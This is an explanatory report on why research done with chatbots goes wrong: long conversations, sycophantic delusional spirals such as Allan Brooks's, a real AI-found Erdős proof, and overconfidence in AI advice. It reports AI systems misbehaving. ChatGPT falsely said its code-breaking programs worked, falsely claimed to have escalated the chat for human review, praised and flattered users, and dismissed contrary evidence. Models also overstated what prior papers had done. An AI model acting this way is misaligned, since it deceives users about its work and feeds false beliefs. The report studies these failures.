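The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.027 is an average over good and bad conversations, after removing helpful and harmful replies together. The 63.7% covers only conversations that had gone badly, and a conversation counts as a success if any one of about six attempts worked. In a typical conversation from this group, 32% of the changes helped, 11% did harm and the rest made no difference.

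There were also several opportunities for an improvement to occur by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the strongest effects, 43 came out the same way in all three runs. The 63.7% is good evidence that a single bad reply can often spoil a conversation. But users could fix far less than that by deleting a reply, because they wouldn't know which one to delete, and how recent a reply was gave almost no clue.

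The content of the replies seems to matter more than their length. In 264 of the conversations, replacing the replies with filler of the same length produced almost exactly the same gain as replacing them with one word.

### Restating everything and starting again

Laban and Hayashi tested two ways for users to protect themselves. In one, the simulated user repeated all the facts so far in every message. In the other, it repeated everything once, at the end. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

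| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then everything at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating all of the user's instructions at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the performance the models had lost. Repeating the earlier instructions in every message recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Neither method removes the chatbot's earlier answers, so wrong ones can still influence the final reply.

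A new conversation does remove them. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask a chatbot that has gone astray to summarize everything they have told it, and then paste the summary into a new chat. Chatbots' scores when they received all the pieces in one message suggest this should work very well. But in that test the researchers supplied an accurate list, while a chatbot's summary might present its own guesses as facts from the user. A summary that includes "Jay needs about 3 hours" would bring the old mistake into the new chat, so it's worth reading the summary before pasting it.

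Huang and colleagues tested a related idea on real conversations, using four models including GPT-5.2 (2025). They kept the user's messages but cut each of the chatbot's earlier replies to a one-sentence summary, written by the same model. A GPT-5 judge often rated the next answer at least as good as one based on the full conversation. When the researchers deleted everything except the latest message, the answers got much worse.

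Starting again without a summary can also waste a lot of time. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, play a version of Twenty Questions against a simulated user. After a wrong guess, starting from scratch took another 42 exchanges on average to reach the right answer. Asking the user to confirm the model's earlier interpretations, in random order, took 22. The researchers' method took 8. It calculated which interpretation was most likely to be wrong, then checked or dropped it.

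Restarting did much better on requests such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city, where it took 3.2 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for the researchers' method. The user could quickly supply the few missing details again. So restarting makes more sense when a person can easily repeat what they know than when much of the information emerged during the conversation.

Asking the chatbot where it went wrong may not help much. When Llama 3.1 8B chose which of its own interpretations to check, recovery took considerably longer than when the researchers' method chose them. A larger model might do better. A user could instead ask the chatbot to list everything it has assumed and then correct the list, which is close to what the simulated user did when confirming interpretations.

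These remedies help only if the person is asking the right question. The first message in Laban and Hayashi's conversations always stated the correct aim. But if the shop owner spends forty messages planning how to beat online sellers and then asks for a summary to start afresh, the summary will probably restate the wrong question clearly and completely. The owner would do better to start the new conversation with the fall in sales and the till records, and leave out the plan.

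### How closely the tests resemble real use

The simulated conversations were unrealistic in ways that could make the losses look too small or too large. The simulated users always gave the model enough information to succeed by the last message, but real people are less thorough. When people in one experiment had to reproduce a complete request through a chat, they passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Laban and Hayashi, who cite that experiment, therefore believe they have underestimated the problem.

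However, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises the simulated users for never objecting when the model assumed something false. A real person who hears "3 hours" might reply straight away that some of the snowballs melt. The paper also argues that early guesses aren't simply errors, and reports that models recover much of the lost performance when another step rewrites the user's messages to make their intent clearer.

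Laban suspects that losses would be even larger when users change their minds partway through a conversation. Such changes may be uncommon. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) examined 75 conversations from a study with real users and found that only 4 contained a genuine reversal of what the user wanted.

Real users do spread their requirements over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) searched 8,133 real conversations for words that signal requirements such as a budget, a place or a deadline. Among the conversations that contained such words, the last message repeated every kind of requirement in only about 26%. The study didn't examine the chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots lost track of requirements.

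Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies in 150 real conversations, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for replies that went wrong because of an earlier reply. Claude found the problem in 14% of the replies and 39% of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 continued with its earlier approach after the user had asked for something different. Other times it reused faulty code or repeated an invented fact. The researchers checked only some of Claude's judgements themselves, and a reply with such a flaw may still have been useful.

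They also found that about 36% of users' later messages made sense on their own. In Laban and Hayashi's test, every message depended on the others. The 39% drop is therefore a poor estimate for chatbot use in general, though it may be closer for someone who works on one problem over many messages.

### When the user doesn't want to stop

Researchers know much less about long sessions in which people do their own research. Laboratory sessions tend to be short. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), 89 people looked for information using a chatbot alongside a search engine. They exchanged an average of about five messages and replies with the chatbot, and the longest conversation had 23. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes five people who could use ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes before writing an essay. All of them stopped early, and one complained that it was hard to review such a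 long chain of responses.

Conversations outside the laboratory can be much longer. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, collected 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. In one 141-turn session, a student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question. ChatGPT changed its answer three times and ended up agreeing with the student. About 90 turns later, it wrongly said that a name broke the naming rules of R, a programming language for statistics. When the student replied that the name was fine, ChatGPT thanked them as if they had praised it.

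Another student spent 91 turns trying to fix a program. ChatGPT apologised in 15 of them but never produced a working fix, and the student eventually gave up. Across all 36 students, apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of more use the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits a mistake and corrects it. But they counted apologies with and without a correction together, and the sample is small. Still, repeated apologies could feel like progress to someone whose program doesn't run. The students were using early versions of ChatGPT, and a 2026 model would probably have fixed the program much sooner.

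*ThoughtTrace*, a 2026 study of real conversations, found that 57% of users' messages extended or deepened the previous task, while only 2.9% tried it again or revised it. Extensions became more common as conversations went on. Users may have kept building on earlier replies because those replies were good, or because they didn't notice what was wrong with them. Either way, if the first question was mistaken, the rest of the conversation can build on that mistake.

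Psychologists have long studied people's reluctance to abandon a failing project, which they call escalation of commitment or the sunk-cost fallacy. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations from this research. People don't want to waste what they have already put in, they believe they have nearly finished, or they feel responsible for the original decision. All of these could easily apply to someone who has spent forty messages on a plan with a chatbot. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), mentioning an earlier investment makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue with a project that has poor prospects. But none of these studies measured how reluctant people are to abandon work they have done with a chatbot.

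In principle, a chatbot could give a more detached opinion. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gave the same kind of choice to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, and found no sunk-cost effect. But the description stated that continuing had poor prospects, which someone doing research usually has to work out. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that GPT-5 persisted more than human players in a game designed to study when people give up on a goal.

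A record of failed work may make a model less likely to change direction. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared AI search programs given a history of failed searches with programs given a neutral history. The results suggest that failed searches can make a program less likely to switch strategy, even after accounting for the history's length, though one model showed almost no change. The chatbot that helped build a plan may therefore be a poor judge of whether to drop it. Some of the longest conversations on record involve users whose chatbots told them their ideas were very important, including people led to believe they had made discoveries when they hadn't.

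## Amateur discoveries made with chatbots, false and real

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario who never finished high school, spent three weeks working with ChatGPT on what he believed was a new kind of mathematics, but he had discovered nothing. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England who had never been to university, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1966. Neither man had the training to tell whether his result was real.

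### From a question about pi to a new mathematics

Brooks's case is unusually well documented because he gave journalists his whole chat history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the conversation took 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counts 19 days, from Brooks's first question to the day he stopped believing in the theory. The model was probably GPT-4o.

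The conversation began on 6 May, when Brooks watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the Times, found the early answers straightforward and accurate. Then Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called the remark incredibly insightful. Thirty-six messages after the first question, by Milton's count, ChatGPT was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

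Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT turned this into a theory, usually called Chronoarithmics, and proposed uses for it, including the knapsack problem, which asks how to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. ChatGPT guided Brooks through running code for this problem, although he had no training in computing and didn't know what the code did.

The conversation then turned to cryptography. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break codes, but when they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the Times, said that a language model will often cheat when asked for code to verify something. Tao also noticed that the theory mixed precise mathematical terms with looser meanings of the same words. That would make a mathematician suspicious, but Brooks saw page after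 page of orderly, confident text.

If Brooks could break the codes that protect banks and governments, he had a duty to warn them. ChatGPT told him to warn them and drafted the messages. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT told him the silence was a sign of how serious his findings were. Milton reports that one cryptography expert did answer and sent Brooks puzzles to crack with his theory, but then stopped responding. The puzzles were probably the best test he was offered, because ChatGPT couldn't make a wrong solution work by describing it well.

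### Why fifty reality checks failed

Brooks was not especially gullible, and he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first night, he asked if he sounded delusional, and it told him he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. A week later he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it said no.

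Brooks put his question to the same chatbot fifty times in one long exchange, so whatever made the first answer wrong could make the others wrong too. If the checks had been independent, and each had even a 10% chance of exposing the theory, the chance of all fifty failing would have been only about 1 in 200. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene so far. By the time Brooks asked, the scene was about a genius making a historic discovery, and telling him to get some sleep would not have fit.

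A new chat might not have fixed this. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had added a memory feature, on by default, that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's previous conversations. Anyone who opens a new chat to get a fresh opinion would therefore need to turn memory off first.

The Times also tested whether the problem was specific to ChatGPT. Its reporters gave excerpts from the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages, to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) and asked for the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both models responded much as ChatGPT had and confirmed the supposed breakthroughs. The test was small, but it suggests that another company's model would have been little help to Brooks given the same messages.

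Gemini eventually helped Brooks, but not the first time he consulted it. According to Milton, Brooks described the theory to Gemini partway through, and it replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein. That may have fairly described how impressive the theory would be if true, but Brooks needed to know whether it was true. On 24 May, realising his earlier prompts had been leading, he opened a new Gemini chat, described the claims as a hypothetical and asked how likely they were to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that they were right at close to 0%. He passed messages between the two chatbots for the next half hour, until ChatGPT said it had made everything up.

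The Times attributes Gemini's better answer to seeing the whole story at once, in a first message, instead of helping to build it. Milton's account suggests that this wasn't enough, because Gemini hadn't helped build the theory the first time either. The wording of the question also seems to have mattered.

A chatbot's account of its own mistakes needs checking like anything else it writes. ChatGPT's confession to Brooks included the false claim that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no way of doing. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found this claim so convincing that he asked the company if it was true.

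### A proof in 80 minutes

Price's problem is number 1196 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} isn't, because 4 divides 12.

Erdős gave each number *a* in a primitive set the score 1/(*a* log *a*), using the natural logarithm, and added up the scores. The prime numbers have the highest possible total, about 1.64. If all the numbers in a set are large, the total has to be lower. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that as the smallest number in the set grows, the highest possible total falls to 1. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had come closest by proving that it falls to about 1.40 or less.

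Price knew none of this history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. He was giving Erdős problems to the AI on an idle Monday afternoon to see what it would produce. He gave this one to GPT-5.4 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, in a single prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* says the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper. The solution looked correct to Price.

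Mathematicians later put the central idea in a fairly simple form. Starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by randomly chosen numbers produces a chain such as 1, 3, 6, 12, in which each number divides all the later ones. With the right probabilities, the chance that the chain lands on a large number *n* is about 1/(*n* log *n*), which is the score Erdős gave *n*. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, because none of its members divides another. The chances of landing on each member therefore can't add up to more than 1. If the members are all large, their scores are almost equal to these chances, so the scores can't add up to much more than 1 either.

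Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard steps, which led slightly in the wrong direction. GPT-5.4 Pro instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but nobody had thought to apply to this problem.

### What the experts did with it

Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge who had worked with him before. Barreto saw that it was special and told experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then produced a shorter version that made the main idea clearer.

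Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Barreto also had the solution checked by computer. Software from the company Math Inc. translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, so nobody had to rely on Price's or ChatGPT's judgement any longer.

In May 2026, eight authors including Alexeev, Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao published *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a paper on the method. They used it to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and a revised version of another that specialists saw as a master theorem for the subject. They also gave a shorter proof that the primes have the highest total. They credit an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro with the first proof of problem 1196, and a similar run with the proof of the other 1966 conjecture. Humans wrote and reviewed the final versions.

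Price's contribution was to choose the problem, run the model, and pass the result to someone who could judge it. He also had much more practice than most chatbot users. He and Barreto had been trying Erdős problems since late 2025, and an AI researcher had given each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits them with getting GPT-5.4 Pro to solve another open problem, which two mathematicians had posed in 2019. According to Castelvecchi, they routinely have ChatGPT check its own proofs and try again until it reports no more errors. This helps, but language models still miss many errors and report some that don't exist.

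Most attempts on hard problems fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, had picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean, so the success rate on easier problems in ordinary language would be higher. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and their result gives some idea of how many failures there may be for each famous success.

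### What made the difference

The two cases differ in at least five ways:

| | Brooks | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Who posed the question** | Nobody; it grew out of the conversation | Erdős and two colleagues, in 1966 |
| **Outside standard of success** | None for the theory itself, though anyone could have tested the claim to break codes | A proof that other people, or a computer, could check |
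| **Who checked** | ChatGPT, and later Gemini | Barreto, then leading experts, then Lean |
| **Length** | 300 hours over 21 days | One prompt and about 80 minutes |
| **Model** | Probably GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) |

Two cases that differ in five ways can't show how much each difference mattered. Price clearly needed a strong model, since GPT-4o would almost certainly have failed to find the proof. It's less clear that a strong model would have helped Brooks. With GPT-5.4 Pro, he might have learned on the first night that the theory was meaningless, or he might have ended up with more convincing programs to support it.

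The other differences are hard to separate because they partly follow from the question each was working on. Price could stop once he had a proof of Erdős's conjecture, while Brooks could always find another application for his theory. The conjecture also made checking easier, because Price had an exact statement to prove, a website full of people who cared about it, and a friend who could read the proof. Brooks wrote to far more experts, but his sweeping claims gave them nothing definite to verify.

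Long conversations make chatbots less accurate, but length seems to matter less when the goal is fixed. Price wrote on the Erdős website that another problem had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning time. Throughout that conversation, it was at least clear what would count as a solution.

Brooks's two attempts with Gemini are more informative than the comparison with Price, because the person and the theory stayed the same. Gemini praised the theory when he asked a leading question, but put its chance of being right close to 0% when he asked a neutral one. This is only one pair of answers, and Gemini might have answered differently on another day. But along with the Times's test, it suggests that the wording of the question and the earlier messages mattered more than which company's chatbot he used, at least with the models of mid-2025.

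An outside standard wasn't enough by itself. Brooks's claim to have broken standard encryption was easy to test in principle, but he left the test to ChatGPT, which falsely reported success. For Price, the standard worked because other people checked the work against it.

### Sycophancy over thousands of messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in the chat histories of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about how to travel faster than light.

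The researchers read samples of the messages and defined 28 types of behaviour, then used Gemini 3 Flash to label every message for these behaviours. Gemini found at least one of six markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. A chart in the paper shows more than 70%, apparently because it counts each user equally, however much they wrote.

Both figures are easy to misread because one of the six markers is restating what the user has said to show understanding, which good teachers also do. This marker appeared in 36% of the chatbots' messages. A more informative marker is attaching grand importance to the user or their ideas, which appeared in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

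Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often combined these behaviours, rephrasing and slightly extending what the user had said, then telling the user that the result was unusual and important. Brooks's remark about a four-dimensional world grew into a theory in much this way. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs, as ChatGPT did when it explained away the experts' silence.

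Conversations tended to continue longer after messages that attached grand importance to the user's ideas. Praise may keep people talking, but people who are already excited may also attract more praise and write more. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study also can't show how often chatbots lead people into false beliefs. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out histories that showed no sign of delusional thinking. They therefore found false beliefs in every user because of how they chose the sample. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether chatbots are less sycophantic in ordinary conversations. The labels are also imperfect. In a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time.

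*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people from a similar online community who had developed ideas with chatbots in fields such as astrophysics, cryptography and philosophy. Their accounts help explain why the praise works. One described the appeal as a shortcut to being remembered, seen and discovered. Some had rejected their families' concerns. Another interviewee refused to give up chatbots even after the experience, because "I'm too productive with them." That may be true of this person's other work, but the feeling of being productive is hard to rely on after such an experience.

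### Newer models and false theories

OpenAI said that reducing sycophancy was one of its aims for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Anthropic said it was training Claude to treat users' theories critically. In the chat histories that Moore and colleagues studied, about 12% of the chats were with GPT-5 and 81% were with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and went along with delusions, but there were too few GPT-5 chats to tell whether it was better than GPT-4o. All of the chats came from people who reported harm, so any model would probably look bad in them.

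The Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were good at objecting to nonsensical questions in the BullshitBench test, which suggests that newer models can reject a false theory presented in one message. But Brooks's first questions were sensible, and the theory grew from them gradually. A fair test of the models of December 2026 would have to build up a theory the same way, over hundreds of messages.

Companies could also use separate software to watch for the problem. Adler found that OpenAI already had programs that could detect ChatGPT agreeing too much with Brooks, but that nothing happened as a result. He recommends that companies use such tools properly and encourage people to start new chats. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

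### When a chatbot makes a new idea sound old

Chatbots can also mislead people in the other direction, by making their new ideas sound old. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, November 2026) took 40 research questions from papers that a conference on language models had just accepted. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the models' searches. As far as the reviewers knew, nobody else had answered these questions.

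Zyskind asked six models about each question in two ways. Writing as someone about to start a project, Zyskind asked whether anyone had already studied the question and let the model reply as it normally would. In a fresh session, Zyskind then gave the model the papers it had found and asked for a yes or no.

| Model (all 2026) | Judged the question unstudied when asked for yes or no | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
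| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

The ordinary answers rarely described the work as already done. They usually presented the question as open, but credited earlier papers with answering most of it. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that this had been substantially studied, but the paper it cited had tested different situations and used much more information about each person.

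Some hedging is reasonable, because most new research builds closely on earlier work. But the models also overstated what the earlier papers had done. Of 43 claims that a paper came very close to answering one of the 40 questions, 34 were wrong. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. So they could usually recognize these errors, but still made them in their ordinary answers.

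Across 22 models that all received the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but they also had larger gaps, because their ordinary answers left out more of what they had concluded. Waiting for a better model may therefore not solve this problem. Zyskind also tried five ways of asking on two of the models, and "Is this research question novel?", an obvious question for an amateur to ask, produced the largest gaps.

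How much harm this does is uncertain. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and decide whether to go ahead with the project. The models recommended explaining what was new 84% of the time after a hedged answer and 23% of the time after a plain one, but they recommended dropping the project only once in 240 cases. People may react more strongly, and an amateur who can't follow the cited papers is unlikely to notice that a chatbot has exaggerated them. Zyskind didn't test this, and most of the questions were about machine learning.

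GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95% when the answer was built from the model's own yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the papers. Telling models to state their judgement first helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound half-solved. A user could copy the better method by asking for a yes or no in one chat, then asking in separate chats exactly what each cited paper leaves unanswered.

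However, a plain answer about novelty would not have helped Brooks. Zyskind also tested questions made by combining real technical terms more or less at random. The answers implied that earlier work had covered the question 19% of the time for plausible combinations, 7% for far-fetched ones and 1% for nonsense. A chatbot could truthfully have told Brooks that nobody had studied Chronoarithmics before him, and he might easily have taken that as encouragement. He needed to ask whether the theory was true.

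### The people who have to read it

Checking all this work often takes much longer than producing it. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI models can write something that looks convincing but takes a lot of time to check for mistakes. Lean can reduce the work, but so far it covers only part of mathematics. Journals also have more to check. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch, while the writing has got worse.

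The pressure is also clear at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Citing arXiv's figures, the Chinese technology journalist 闻 (2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In the artificial intelligence category, they grew more than sixfold. Not all of these papers are bad, and many come from professional researchers. The figures don't show how many come from amateurs with chatbots.

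In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. The announcement by Thomas Dietterich, quoted by 404 Media, requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes or a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a reputable journal or conference has already accepted them.

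In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). The peer-review condition applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and arXiv typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers. Co-authors usually share responsibility if they agreed to be named on the paper.

The rule doesn't forbid using AI. Alexeev and colleagues state that GPT-5.4 Pro produced their first proof, and they checked it. The rule also doesn't catch every false result. Someone in Brooks's position could remove the invented references and stray remarks and still submit a false theory, and a moderator would have to read it to discover that it was false. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*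 (2026).

arXiv added a simpler limit on 1 October. Each author can now submit two papers a month, and a rejected paper counts towards the limit because moderators still have to spend time on it. Gault (2026) reports that they were struggling to keep up. arXiv nevertheless received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, but so far it hasn't reversed the growth.

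A limit on the number of papers doesn't separate good ones from bad, and neither does an expert who stops opening messages from strangers. The experts who ignored Brooks saved some time, and they were right about his theory. But as such messages multiply, experts will be more tempted to ignore them all, and an amateur who has a real proof but no one like Barreto to vouch for it will find it harder to get anyone to look.

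## Confidence, understanding and the feeling of having saved time

Allan Brooks felt certain of a meaningless theory, and Liam Price thought a real proof looked correct. Most people who do research with a chatbot have similar feelings about more ordinary results. They may feel that the answer is right, that they understand it, and that they saved time. Any of these feelings can be wrong while the others are right. The shop owner who asked about online sellers may rightly trust the report's figures but be unable to explain them. The owner may also feel that the chatbot saved three days of work, even though nobody would have written the report without it.

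### Confidence in wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants, chosen at random, had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model from the Chinese company StepFun. The researchers picked details that people rarely describe online, so the model was wrong almost every time.

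These are the results of the third experiment for people with no money at stake:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 30 | 76 |

On average, the people without AI were about as confident as they should have been. The people with AI were much more confident and much less accurate. A small part of the difference in confidence comes from those who declined to answer, who presumably weren't confident. But even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the people who answered without AI would have averaged only about 36.

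Only this experiment measured confidence, but two others found a similar drop in accuracy. Across all three, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%. If people had used the advice only when they had no idea of the answer, the number of correct answers wouldn't have fallen. Some must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for a wrong one.

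Other participants in the third experiment earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. This works out to an average loss of about 8 cents for people without AI and 38 cents for people with it. Anyone who declined all six questions would have broken even. The payments did help a little, as people consulted the AI 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 and got 17% right instead of 10%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a reminder of the payments beside every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions and people without it declined 41%.

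Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't easily have known that. Nobody told them which model they were using, and anyone accustomed to chatbots that are usually right had some reason to trust this one.

The loss of accuracy is a poor guide to research with a good chatbot. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (all 2026) often got the other film questions right, but all three got Monica's vehicle wrong. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited a database of cars in films and picked the wrong Toyota. If a chatbot answers 90% of someone's questions correctly, a confidence of 76 is slightly too low, and following its advice is much better than answering alone and getting 28% right.

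The unwillingness to say "I don't know" is more likely to carry over to a mostly accurate chatbot. It would do harm only on the remaining 10% of questions, but the user wouldn't know which ones those were. This is a guess, because the researchers haven't tested how people behave when the advice is usually right.

Some experiments have compared good advice with bad. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. People with a financial incentive to persuade had less influence than the chatbot. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found that when an AI search tool was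 reliable, people who used it to research products decided about as accurately as those who used an ordinary search engine, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

People don't trust every artificial adviser this readily. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence, and used it less than they should have. The novices in the written biology trial often made the same mistake. In all these experiments, people's trust didn't closely follow the quality of the advice, and they can trust it too much or too little.

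### Why fluent answers are convincing

When asked about Monica's vehicle, Step 3.5 Flash answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and that the car reflects her practical and resourceful nature. The year and the comment about her character make the answer sound as if it came from someone who had watched the film closely. Such details usually suggest that a person knows the subject, because they are hard to supply without that knowledge, but a language model can supply them just as easily when it has named the wrong car.

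According to *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), whether people check an answer depends partly on two feelings. A feeling of rightness makes further thought seem unnecessary, and a feeling of error prompts it. Someone who works out an answer alone has many chances to feel that something is wrong, such as when they forget a name, find two websites that disagree, or add up a column twice and get different totals. A chatbot's answer comes without these difficulties. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links their absence to people, especially novices, accepting answers instead of verifying them.

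Length can also make an answer more convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A twelve-page report may therefore convince someone more than a one-page report with the same evidence.

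An expert reading the same smooth text can sense errors in its content. Terence Tao saw that Brooks's theory used precise mathematical terms loosely. A doctor who read GPT-4o's advice to lie down in a dark room would have wondered about the stiff neck. Experts notice such things because they have seen many correct answers and know what these usually contain. A newcomer has to judge by structure and tone, which a chatbot gets right whether or not the content is correct. Even someone who had seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* once would have an advantage over a newcomer, because they might remember that the car was blue.

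A little training in a subject may not be enough to protect people from misleading AI answers. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation. The trial included no experienced doctors, so it can't show how much better they would have resisted the misleading explanations.

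### How well people understand what they have read

A person can accept a correct answer without understanding it well enough to use it. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied this in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (October 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice for the friend.

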